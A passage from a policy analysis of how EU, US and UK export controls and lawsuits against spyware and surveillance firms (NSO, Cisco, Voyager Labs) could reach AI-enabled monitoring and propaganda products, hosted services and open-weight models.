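A system that combines monitoring and posting is harder to classify. In the Chinese "cyber special operations", the same teams profiled dissidents, impersonated them and filed false reports against their accounts. Suppose an EU company sold software for all of this as two modules. The monitoring module might need a licence, while the posting module would not. If the company sold everything as one product, whether it needed a licence could depend on which function an official considered the main one. The company would then have a reason to describe the product as a communications platform with some audience research, to avoid the licence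 requirement.

The Council tells exporters to consider whether their products could be used to violate freedom of speech or the right to "free, equal and secret elections", both of which propaganda can harm. But this applies only to products that might be cyber-surveillance items, which excludes a system that fills an election campaign with invented voters.

### Article 5 and what an exporter has to know

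Under Article 5, an unlisted item that meets the definition needs a licence only if it is also connected with internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. A national authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence because the item is or may be intended for such use. An exporter that is "aware" of such an intention must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

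According to the Council, awareness means positive knowledge, and the mere possibility of abuse isn't enough. Suppose a company is selling Product B to the interior ministry of a country that jails journalists. The country's record is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove how the ministry plans to use the product. The company would have much stronger evidence if the ministry asked for a demonstration using the accounts of three opposition reporters.

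This standard could reward a company for not asking questions, so the Council adds that exporters can't be passive. They have to take steps to find out. Besides the warning signs in the product's advertising and the customer's record, they should look for:

- evidence that someone has used the item for unlawful surveillance of an EU country or an EU citizen
- signs that the item could help to set up or customise a system with a known history of abuse
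- a customer that belongs to an armed force with a record of repression in a conflict
- a customer that has previously exported surveillance tools to countries where they contributed to repression

The last sign could be useful against resellers. None of the signs requires the exporter to understand how the AI works, which helps because the seller of Product B may know much more about its customer than about the model inside the product.

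An exporter might also try to reduce the danger by limiting how many searches a customer can run or how many results it can download. Van Daalen and colleagues warn that customers can generally get around such limits. They want exporters to show that the limits work and to record why whenever they decide that a product isn't a cyber-surveillance item.

Article 5 lets EU countries lower the threshold for requiring a licence, so that an exporter needs one if it has grounds for suspecting abuse. By October 2024, only five had introduced automatic licensing requirements under this provision. Another provision lets the Commission publish details of an item and, where appropriate, its destinations, but only after all member states have notified one another of essentially identical transactions. Nobody had used it by October 2024.

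Bromley and Maletta knew of no report that any authority or exporter had ever triggered the main catch-all. In March 2026, Bromley and Brockmann still knew of none. They suspect this is partly because the definition is narrow and the rule requires a link to abuse. Exporters also seem unsure how to apply the rule. Businesses had asked for practical examples and case studies, but the Council's guidelines contain no case studies.

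After almost five years, there was no public example of a sale blocked under Article 5, let alone one involving a language model. Authorities may still have used it, since they normally invoke it by sending the exporter a letter that outsiders may never see. Some companies may also have dropped sales after checking their customers. Bromley and Brockmann recommended in 2026 that EU governments amend Article 5 to capture unlisted hacking tools, and the Commission's evaluation of the regulation gives them an opportunity to do so.

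### America reviews human rights, if there is an application

US policy mentions censorship directly, unlike the EU definition. Before October 2020, American officials considered human rights only when reviewing items controlled for "crime control" reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020) extended this review to licence applications for all items except those controlled because they are in short supply.

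The law firm Steptoe's *New Human Rights Licensing Policy Under US Export Controls* quotes the abuses that licensing officials should consider, including "censorship, surveillance, detention, or excessive use of force". ArentFox Schiff's *Human Rights Now Part of US Export Licensing Review* explains that officials no longer need evidence of past violations, because a risk of future ones is enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security had telecommunications and information-security products partly in mind, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra.

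An official reviewing Product A, the moderation classifier, could therefore object that a state-owned network would use it to hide criticism of the president. But the official would see the sale only if the exporter needed a licence for some other reason. If no entry on the US list covers the product, most buyers can receive it without a licence, so a policy that names censorship could easily miss it.

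In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed rules that would require more license applications. Some would restrict exports to foreign intelligence and security customers, and these were still not final in August 2026. Another would control facial recognition systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning", according to Bromley and Maletta, who still described it as a proposal in September 2025.

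Even if the Bureau adopted the proposals, they would treat Product B, which was designed for police forces, inconsistently. A sale to an intelligence agency in one of the countries concerned would need a licence, but a sale to the same country's police would not, because Product B isn't a listed item.

### Britain looks at the buyer

Britain's catch-all, which the government widened in 2022, avoids most of these difficulties because it depends on the buyer, not the product's purpose. According to Bromley and Brockmann, it covers the military and paramilitary forces, police, and security and intelligence services of embargoed destinations such as China. It also covers anyone who buys, develops, produces or uses items on their behalf.

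The rule also covers people acting on behalf of these bodies, which matters because governments hire contractors for both monitoring and propaganda. If a British company sold Product C to a Chinese firm that ran fake accounts for the police, officials could require a licence without deciding whether propaganda counts as surveillance or showing that the police planned to violate anyone's rights.

A British official told Bromley and Brockmann in December 2025 that the amended controls had caught exports of different types of surveillance technology. On the available evidence, this makes the British rule more successful than Article 5. But the official didn't give numbers or name the products, so it's unclear whether any of them analysed social media.

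The British rule's simplicity has two drawbacks. The rule could cover a harmless translation program for a Chinese police force as readily as a tool for finding dissidents, so officials have to decide which sales are worth stopping. It also doesn't cover sales to police in a repressive country that isn't an embargoed destination, whereas Article 5 can apply to exports to any country outside the EU.

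### How the four products compare

The table applies these tests to each product as described at the start. "Disputed" means that informed readers of the EU rules disagree.

| Test | A: moderation classifier | B: police monitoring system | C: persona-management system | D: general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5A001.j: analyses traffic on an internet backbone | No | No | No | No |
| 5D001.e: police analysis of data from communications companies | No | Only with an added module | No | No |
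| Main purpose is surveillance | No | Yes | No | No |
| Surveillance is covert | Usually not | Disputed | Possibly, when it profiles targets | Depends on the customer |
| Analyses data from information systems | Yes | Yes | When it reads targets' posts | If the customer asks |
| Purely commercial use | Often | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| **EU cyber-surveillance item** | **No** | **Probably** | **No, except perhaps a separate profiling module** | **No** |
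| British catch-all, if the buyer is the Chinese police | Can apply | Can apply | Can apply | Can apply to a delivered copy |

Only Product B has a good chance of meeting the EU definition, and even then its exporter would need a licence only if Article 5's conditions on use were met. Changing Product A's policy to target criticism of officials instead of harassment wouldn't change its classification, because the software would still sort posts and its original purpose would still be moderation. It would come closer to the definition if the maker redesigned it to identify the people posting and rank them for the police.

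### Why most states left social-media analytics alone

The European Parliament and human rights groups have called for controls on some overt surveillance tools, a category that includes social-media analytics and facial recognition. According to Bromley and Maletta, most governments have refused because they fear disrupting trade in legitimate cybersecurity products. When the EU was revising its regulation, the Commission proposed extending controls to biometric tools, but industry and some member states resisted.

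Van Daalen and colleagues describe the industry's wider objections to the new catch-all. Trade groups said it would create legal uncertainty and that technology companies couldn't realistically assess human rights as part of everyday sales. They also warned that a vague definition might delay essential exports and drive companies out of Europe.

These objections have some force for social-media analytics. Van Daalen and colleagues divide such software into three parts, which collect posts, analyse them and display the results, perhaps as a map of people's connections. A researcher investigating a propaganda network needs all three, as does a police force looking for protesters. A control-list entry that described only these functions would cover the software both of them use, as well as the software companies use to study their customers.

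But the objections are weaker against a rule limited to particular buyers. Britain's rule doesn't require a soft-drink company to get a licence for studying its customers' posts, because the company is neither a police force nor working for one. EU governments could also act without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement or for one another, since the regulation lets each of them control unlisted items for human rights reasons. Germany and Spain have already adopted national controls on data-retention systems, which store communications records for police and intelligence agencies to use later. Either country could do the same for police systems that analyse public posts.

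## Can export licensing reach cloud access and downloadable models?

If Germany or Spain put police monitoring systems on its national list, the control would apply only when a company exported one, and whether it has exported one depends partly on how the customer gets the software. Suppose a company in Berlin offers Product B, the police monitoring system, to an interior ministry outside the EU. The company could install the software on the ministry's computers, or keep it on a server and let officers log in (software as a service). The ministry could instead download an open-weight model and have its own staff build something similar.

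| Delivery | Who the exporter is | What counts as the export | What an authority could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software installed abroad | The seller | Shipping the software or sending it electronically | A contract and a named customer, but often nothing at the border |
| Access through a website or API | Usually the software company, possibly the server's owner | Uploading the software or granting access, depending on the country | Little, unless the provider shares its contracts and access logs |
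| Open weights | Whoever publishes them | Publication, which is generally exempt | The release itself, but not what people do with their copies |

Even the installed version may be hard to trace. Brockmann explains in a SIPRI analysis that electronic transfers are much less visible to licensing offices than physical shipments, so officials may need to audit a company and search its computers to prove a violation.

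### When logging in counts as an export

Brockmann and Héau's *Spyware as a service* (SIPRI, 2025) divides a cloud sale into four acts that could each be an export. The software company uploads its program to a server, which may belong to another firm. It then gives the customer access. The server's owner may also gain access for maintenance. Finally, the customer downloads the data the program has collected. To decide which of these acts needs a licence, officials may have to establish where the server and all three parties are, and who really controlled access.

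Governments disagree about which act requires an export licence, even within the EU. Germany's licensing office requires one when a company uploads controlled software to a server outside the EU, and may require another for giving access to a user outside the EU. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom look at where the user is instead. A company that put a listed product on a server in Singapore for a customer in Paris would therefore need a licence for the upload under the German approach, but probably not under the Dutch one. Some governments don't seem to have decided which approach to take.

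The United States has traditionally been more permissive. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that its export rules didn't cover the provision of computing power through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014. It also took the view that a company isn't exporting a commercial or dual-use program when it hosts the program on a US server and lets foreigners use it, provided they can't download it and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. Someone who uses Product D, the general-purpose model, through an API normally receives only its answers, so on this view the model hasn't been exported.

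Brockmann and Héau describe another US position, under which access to controlled software isn't in itself an export if end-to-end encryption keeps the cloud company and its staff from reaching the software. This doesn't apply if the recipient is on the Entity List or the server is in a country under an arms embargo. Software companies like this approach because they can meet a technical standard instead of getting a licence. But encryption mainly protects the software from outsiders, and the danger with Product B comes from the paying customer. Brockmann and Héau worry that officials will give less attention to end users, and that investigators will find it harder to reconstruct who had access.

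None of this stopped the US government from imposing export controls on two hosted Anthropic models in June 2026.

Hosting does make it easier to stop abuse. A provider can close an account the same day it learns of abuse, as Anthropic did with Mali's, whereas an installed copy can keep working for years. The provider may also have a record of what the customer did. A licence for cloud access could require the company to keep those records and suspend the service on request, which would give officials more control than they have over a program on a ministry's own computers. This would work only if the provider knew who its customer was.

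### Services that send nothing abroad

Some sellers run the software themselves instead of giving customers access to it. A firm in Lisbon could use Product C, the persona-management system, to run two hundred accounts for a foreign political party. The party would pay the firm and receive a monthly report, while the software stayed in Lisbon.

Bromley and Brockmann discuss the same problem in the case of hackers for hire. Export controls apply when a controlled item crosses a border, and a hacking service might not send one. The Wassenaar and EU lists do cover technical assistance, such as training and consulting, if a customer requires it to develop, produce or use a listed item. Routine support is exempt. Germany goes further and controls technical support for surveillance tools that a company has already exported. But no entry covers persona-management systems, so these rules don't apply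 to assistance with them.

One government official told Bromley and Brockmann that other instruments might be better for regulating hacking services. Switzerland and several other countries, for example, have licensing systems for private security firms. A government could regulate influence-for-hire firms in a similar way without having to decide whether their software had been exported. It would still have to find the firms, which can be difficult when concealment is the main service they sell.

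### Why published models are exempt

The Wassenaar list generally exempts software and technology "in the public domain", meaning that people can obtain and pass them on without any restriction other than copyright. Brockmann notes that basic scientific research is also generally exempt. The United States has a similar exemption for published material.

The exemption for published material has a practical basis. A licensing officer assesses a particular recipient and use, but someone who publishes a program or a scientific paper has no list of recipients to submit. Without the exemption, a researcher might need government permission before putting ordinary work online, and officials would have to consider every possible recipient.

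The exemption covers published classifiers and open-weight models, whether officials class the models' weights as software or as technology. The interior ministry could download gpt-oss-safeguard and give it a policy that prohibits criticism of officials without anyone needing a licence.

Some open-weight models come with terms that forbid certain uses or set conditions for passing the model on. A government might argue that such a model isn't in the public domain, but winning that argument would achieve little once thousands of people had copied the files.

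But the exemption doesn't cover everything built from a published model. If the Berlin company trained an open-weight model on a police force's private files and sold the result only to police, neither the new weights nor the software around them would be in the public domain. Officials could therefore still require a licence for Product B, even if the model inside it were free, as long as the complete product fell under a control.

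### The American control on model weights

The United States briefly had a control-list entry for the models themselves. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also created entry 4E091 for model weights. The entry covered only the largest models, those trained with at least 10^26 calculations, and excluded any whose weights were public.

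According to GAO, the rule took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. They never had to comply because, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Commerce Department announced in a press release on 13 May that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. American companies and allied governments had objected to it.

A press release doesn't remove a regulation, so 4E091 remained in the regulations, but the Bureau didn't enforce it. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. The Bureau deleted the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

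If the Bureau had enforced the entry, companies would have found it harder to send their most advanced weights to foreign data centres, but the entry would probably have done little about influence operations. The operators who used ChatGPT received text rather than weights, and those who ran their own models could choose ones the entry didn't cover.

### What replaced it

The rule that deleted 4E091 deals with remote access, but to chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such companies after receiving the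 chips. Wiley concludes that the rule significantly narrows the Bureau's old position on cloud computing without entirely reversing it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security includes "weaponized disinformation" among the threats that justify the rule. But the threshold is so high that it would affect few propagandists. A data centre reaches the threshold when it provides such companies with more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them.

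- Chips needed to reach the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760
- Chips needed to run the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard: 1

An operator could therefore run hundreds of copies of that model without bringing a data centre to the threshold, although other Chinese customers' use would count towards the same total. The rule also exempts the commercial recommender systems that social networks use, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security. These systems help decide which posts people see, and evidence from threat reports suggests that distribution often matters more to a propagandist than the writing.

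Governments can also regulate remote use by attaching conditions to hardware sales. A January US rule on chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to screen its customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A similar condition on Product B could require a foreign reseller to check who logs in.

Congress has considered giving the Bureau clearer powers. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let the Bureau license remote access to controlled items and penalise violations. It would cover goods, software and technology whose use "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes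 Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

The Senate version, announced in December 2025, concentrates on access through cloud infrastructure services (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that the bill defines these services too narrowly. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July 2026, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). It will lapse if the current Congress, which ends in early January 2027, doesn't pass it.

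Even if the House version became law, it wouldn't by itself require a licence for Product D, because it extends existing controls to remote access, and the US list has no entry for model weights now that 4E091 is gone. The bill might have a larger effect through the Entity List, whose restrictions aren't limited to items on the control list. The Bureau could try to apply those restrictions to a listed propaganda contractor's use of an American API.

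A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that Representatives Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced it in June. The bill mainly addresses Chinese access to advanced chips, but these reports could also give officials some information about who is using a hosted service, which they now lack.

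### Operators who run their own models

Any control on hosted models gives operators another reason to run their own, and some already do. In September 2025, the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian-linked network of fake news websites, was using versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models that had been modified to refuse fewer requests. CopyCop ran these models on its own servers, so no AI company could cut off its access to them by closing an account.

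The Chinese police teams behind the "cyber special operations" also seem to have run open-weight models themselves, although OpenAI couldn't confirm this. Its investigators found cartoons from the campaign against Sanae Takaichi on Pixiv, where the account that posted them had labelled four out of five as AI-generated. The cartoons did not seem to come from OpenAI's models, which is decent evidence that the operators had another image generator, though it could have been a hosted service rather than one they ran themselves.

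Supporters of licensing can reply that the best hosted models remain stronger than the best open ones. This matters for difficult work, such as building and repairing a monitoring system. If OpenAI had blocked the sellers of the Qianyue assistant earlier, the tool might have taken longer to build, but its code mostly called a small Llama model, so it wouldn't have needed ChatGPT to run. Hosted models have less of an advantage for propaganda, since researchers made the same Llama model as persuasive as a much larger hosted one. Restricting hosted models may therefore slow the engineers more than the people who write the posts.

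They can also reply that a model is only one part of what customers buy, and that downloading one would not provide the rest. A police force needs software that collects posts, keeps working when a website changes its layout and displays the results in a form that officers can use. A propagandist needs accounts with convincing histories and an audience. A user linked to the Russian network Rybar offered clients services that included running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual website of supposed investigative journalism about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of accounts to amplify the message.

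This is a good argument for regulating complete systems, whose sellers have contracts, staff and customers. It is less useful when the sellers are outside the regulator's jurisdiction, as Rybar, GoLaxy and Geedge Networks are for American and European regulators.

### Which of the sample products could a licence reach?

Product B is the best candidate for licensing. Officials can identify its maker and usually its customer, and the police would lose updates and support if the maker withdrew. A licence could cover the installed version and, in countries that treat access as an export, the hosted one. A police force could still build its own system from open models, but it would need engineers and a steady supply of data.

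Export licensing could also apply to Product C when a company sells the software to a foreign customer, if a government has written a control that covers it or the buyer falls under a rule like Britain's. If the company keeps the software at home and sells only the finished campaign, ordinary export licensing would not apply.

Product A, the moderation classifier, also has an identifiable seller, but refusing a sale would achieve less. A state-owned network could replace it with a published classifier and a new policy. The replacement might be slower or less accurate, but a censor can often tolerate that.

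Whether export licensing can reach Product D depends almost entirely on how the product is delivered. A government could restrict a named customer's access to a hosted model, but it would need a legal basis for treating access as an export and a provider that could recognise the customer. Once a developer has published the weights, users can download them without a sale that a government could license.

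## What have lawsuits against spyware and surveillance companies achieved?

A lawsuit can reach some sellers that export licensing misses, because the plaintiff doesn't have to show that a product crossed a border or matched a control-list entry. But the plaintiff must show that the company broke a law or contract, and must sue in a court that has jurisdiction over it. Over the past fifteen years, platforms, victims and prosecutors have tried to meet these requirements in several ways in cases against the makers of spyware and surveillance systems.

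### WhatsApp against NSO Group

In April and May 2019, the Israeli company NSO Group used WhatsApp's servers to attack the phones of about 1,400 people with its Pegasus spyware. The targets included journalists, human rights activists and political dissidents, according to Davis Polk, the law firm that represented WhatsApp and its parent company, Meta. WhatsApp and Meta sued NSO in California that October.

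US courts generally can't hear claims against foreign governments, and NSO first argued that it shared this immunity because it worked for them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks lawsuits against companies, reports that the trial court rejected the argument in July 2020, ruling that a private company doesn't become immune by acting as a government's agent. An appeals court agreed in November 2021. The US Supreme Court asked the American government for its views and then refused to hear the case in January 2023, according to the docket in Certpool's *NSO Group Technologies Limited, et al. v. WhatsApp Inc., et al*. By then, no court had decided whether NSO had done anything wrong.

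NSO also argued that Israeli law prevented it from handing over most of the evidence WhatsApp wanted. According to Davis Polk's *Landmark summary judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp*, Judge Phyllis Hamilton rejected this argument in November 2023 and later ordered NSO to produce the source code for Pegasus. On 20 December 2024, she ruled without a trial that NSO was liable under computer-fraud and contract law.

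The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without permission or beyond the permission given. NSO could send messages through WhatsApp's servers, as any user can. But it had also built the WhatsApp Installation Server. According to *WhatsApp v NSO Group* (2024), Hamilton's order, this system let clients send files that ultimately allowed them to monitor their targets. She ruled that NSO had exceeded its permission and had also violated California's computer-fraud law. NSO had broken WhatsApp's terms of service as well.

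WhatsApp's case was based on what NSO had done to WhatsApp's computers and on NSO's breach of its contract with WhatsApp, so WhatsApp didn't need to prove that any target was innocent or that any government had violated human rights.

Techdirt's *Federal Judge Says NSO Group Violated CFAA* calls WhatsApp's win limited. NSO refused to give WhatsApp the source code, so the court accepted allegations that the code might have disproved, though Techdirt doubts it would have. EPIC, a US privacy group, reports that Judge Hamilton penalised NSO for withholding evidence. A defendant that cooperated might have a better chance of contesting similar claims.

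### Who operated Pegasus?

Evidence in the case went against NSO's longstanding claims that its customers operated Pegasus and that it didn't know whom they were targeting. The Record reported testimony from a former employee of an NSO affiliate that a customer only had to enter a phone number and press "Install". Forbidden Stories quotes a filing in which installing the spyware and extracting the data were "a matter for NSO and the system to take care of".

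The filings also showed how NSO responded when WhatsApp repaired its software. CyberScoop reports that WhatsApp disabled an attack method called Heaven in 2018. NSO used another, called Eden, for the 2019 attacks. It then developed a third, Erised, which worked until at least May 2020, seven months after WhatsApp sued.

Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) concludes from NSO training material and technical documents disclosed in the case that spyware vendors continue to help keep such systems running. Officials reviewing a licence application might not have learned this from a product description.

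A company that operates a system for its customers can't easily claim it merely sold them a tool. An influence-for-hire firm would therefore find it harder to blame its clients, because it often creates the accounts, writes the posts and decides when to publish them. The provider of Product D, the general-purpose model, also processes every request on its own servers, but the customer decides whom to address and what to ask for.

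### $167 million becomes $4 million

In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167.3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Hamilton found the punitive award excessive, as Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, reported that October. She reduced it to nine times the compensation:

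- Compensation: $444,719
- Punitive damages: 9 × $444,719 = $4,002,471
- Final judgment: $4,447,190

American courts seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, which could be a serious problem in a case about fake accounts. A platform that had spent $50,000 finding and removing them could expect at most $450,000 in punitive damages, nine times that amount. For comparison, the Rybar-linked plan for Africa had a budget of up to $600,000 a year.

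The injunction may matter more to NSO than the money. Hamilton permanently barred the company from targeting WhatsApp's users. CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports that she noted the harm to Meta's business was fundamental, given the nature of WhatsApp. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) reports that Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during NSO's appeal.

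NSO's appeal challenges the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). The institute and a coalition of eleven other organisations filed separate briefs in May 2026. The coalition's brief, Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), argues that the injunction protects journalists and activists and that NSO threatens US national security.

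### Proving a violation without revealing how you found it

Enforcing the injunction has already proved difficult. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) reported in June that Meta was asking the court to hold NSO in contempt. Meta said it had disrupted new NSO-linked attempts to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links.

On 16 October, Hamilton rejected WhatsApp's request to hold NSO in contempt. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that WhatsApp relied on one of Meta's security engineers, who had found 23 new accounts. The engineer said the accounts' registration patterns, devices and connections to NSO's infrastructure resembled earlier NSO testing. WhatsApp withheld the details because it feared that spyware companies would use them to avoid detection. Hamilton considered withholding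 them a "calculated risk" and found that the evidence wasn't clear and convincing.

Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, warned that requiring such disclosures could also help foreign intelligence services and criminals. Apple had faced a similar problem in its own case against NSO. It dropped the case in September 2024 because continuing might expose "vital security information", so no court ruled on whether NSO had wronged Apple.

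A platform that sued the operator of Product C, the persona-management system, would probably face the same choice. To connect two hundred accounts to one company, the platform might have to explain which devices, addresses or posting habits they shared. The operator could then change all of these before its next campaign.

### When the victims sue

The people whose phones Pegasus infected have had less success against NSO in American courts. Journalists and other staff at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, sued NSO in November 2022. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*, Pegasus infected their phones at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021. They wanted NSO to delete their data and name the client that ordered the surveillance.

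A judge dismissed *Dada v. NSO Group* in March 2024, calling the case "entirely foreign". The Ninth Circuit revived it in 2025 in *Lizarraga v. NSO Group Technologies Limited*, with one of the three judges dissenting. EPIC argued that NSO could no longer call an American court inconvenient, because its witnesses had already testified at the WhatsApp trial in California.

On 30 September 2026, the trial court dismissed the journalists' case again. They had argued that the attacks used compromised infrastructure in California, but *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they failed to establish that the court had jurisdiction. They plan to appeal. Nearly four years after they sued, no court has decided whether NSO wronged them.

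A few other victims have got further. In August 2025, a federal judge in Oregon let part of a claim by Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, go ahead against DarkMatter, an Emirati company, and three people connected with it. The decision in *Alhathloul v. DarkMatter Group* (2025) came before any trial, so it didn't establish that the allegations were true.

In Britain, victims have tried suing the governments that used the spyware instead of the companies that sold it. Two Bahraini dissidents living there allege that Bahrain infected their computers with FinSpy, and that they suffered psychiatric harm when they found out. British law lifts a foreign state's immunity if an act in the United Kingdom causes death, personal injury or property damage. In July 2026, the UK Supreme Court held in *The Kingdom of Bahrain v Shehabi and another* that hacking a computer in Britain counts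 as an act in the United Kingdom even if the hacker is abroad. Two of the five judges disagreed, and one of them, Lord Leggatt, argued that an agent typing commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, even if the affected computer is in London.

That case now returns to a lower court. Another dissident, Ghanem Al-Masarir, has already won against Saudi Arabia, which stopped defending itself after losing on immunity. Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk (2026) report in *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States* that he was awarded about £100,000 for psychiatric injury and more than £2.5 million for earnings lost because depression ended his YouTube career. They caution that a government that did defend itself could dispute whether it operated the spyware and whether the spyware caused the injury.

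This route fits influence operations poorly. Someone abroad can post lies about a dissident without interfering with a device in Britain, so even the majority's reasoning might not apply. The victim must also show personal injury or damage to physical property, and a ruined reputation alone doesn't count as either. An exile who became seriously ill after months of threats from fake accounts would have a better case than a voter who read misleading posts.

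### Did Cisco help China persecute Falun Gong?

Many victims want to hold a vendor responsible for what its customer did with the product. Falun Gong practitioners tried this in 2011 by suing the American networking company Cisco over China's Golden Shield surveillance system. Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999.

The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had customised the system for persecuting them. According to the dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), which summarises the complaint, Cisco promised in its marketing to tailor the technology to the Communist Party's campaign against Falun Gong, and called the movement's members "viruses" in internal files. Engineers in the United States allegedly built software that analysed patterns of online activity to identify individual believers, and Cisco allegedly kept upgrading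 the system. Officials then allegedly used the information to arrest and torture people. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* reports that Cisco denies wrongdoing and says it doesn't customise products to facilitate repression.

If the allegations are true, the customisation is strong evidence that the company knew how the police would use its products. A company that sells ordinary routers may not know this, but one that builds a feature for identifying members of a banned religion would struggle to claim ignorance.

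The Supreme Court did not decide that question. The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in US federal courts over violations of international law. On 23 June 2026, the Court ruled six to three that judges may not create new rights to sue under that law, so nobody can use it to sue a company for aiding and abetting such violations. The majority's main reasons were that only Congress should create rights to sue, and that these cases can damage foreign relations because they require American judges to examine the conduct of other governments.

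One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act, which covers anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. Eight of the nine justices agreed that this word doesn't cover people who merely help the torturer.

Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Court had left virtually every future plaintiff without redress under the 1789 law. The ruling also removes a source of pressure on companies. Few plaintiffs had won final judgments under the law, but the majority acknowledged that many others had obtained large settlements. Congress could still create liability for vendors, and the decision doesn't affect claims like WhatsApp's under computer-fraud or contract law.

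### Criminal cases in Europe

French prosecutors can pursue the theory that the American Court rejected. In 2021, investigating judges charged executives of Amesys with complicity in torture over the company's sale of an internet surveillance system to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. They also charged executives of a related company, Nexa Technologies, over sales to Egypt, but an appeals court later annulled those charges. Such charges let an investigation continue and are not a finding of guilt. To convict, a court would have to find that the defendants helped with particular crimes, not just that they sold to a brutal government.

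In May 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without the required export licence. Campaigners had filed a criminal complaint in 2019, after researchers found the group's FinSpy spyware on a website designed to attract supporters of the Turkish opposition. The charge requires prosecutors to prove that the managers exported a controlled product without permission. They don't have to prove how the Turkish authorities used it, or that anyone was tortured. The company had filed for insolvency in 2022.

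In February 2026, an Athens court convicted four people connected with Intellexa, the company behind the Predator spyware, of offences that included violating the secrecy of phone communications. The court suspended their prison sentences while they appealed. No government official was among the defendants, although the Greek surveillance scandal had raised the question of who ordered the spying.

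Individuals can face prison in these prosecutions, which a company may find harder to treat as a business expense than damages. But the prosecutions depend on a prosecutor willing to investigate a firm that may have supplied the prosecutor's own government.

### Voyager's 38,000 fake accounts

The case closest to influence and monitoring tools is Meta's January 2023 lawsuit against Voyager Labs, which did not involve spyware. Voyager, a British company, sold software that helped police forces and companies gather information about people. According to Courthouse News, Meta alleged that Voyager had created more than 38,000 fake Facebook accounts and used them to collect posts, likes, photos and friend lists from more than 600,000 people.

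Meta acknowledged in *Leading the Fight Against Scraping-for-Hire* (Romero, 2023) that Voyager had not compromised Facebook itself. Voyager used fake accounts to collect information that people could view on the site. Meta also said Voyager had used computers and networks in several countries to hide its activity, including when Facebook tried to verify the accounts.

Voyager argued that Meta had never shown that the two had a contract. According to MediaPost's *Analytics Company Voyager Labs Settles Scraping Battle With Meta*, Voyager said Meta seemed to be arguing that there must be a contract because Facebook has billions of users and Voyager was allegedly one of them. The judge rejected this defence in May 2024. Meta had sent letters from 2017 onwards identifying the terms that Voyager was breaking, and Voyager had kept using the sites, so the judge found it plausible that Voyager had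 accepted the terms.

The companies settled that December. Voyager agreed to stop collecting data from Facebook and Instagram, delete what it had taken, and pay Meta an undisclosed sum. Because they settled, the court never decided Meta's claim that Voyager had also violated computer-fraud law.

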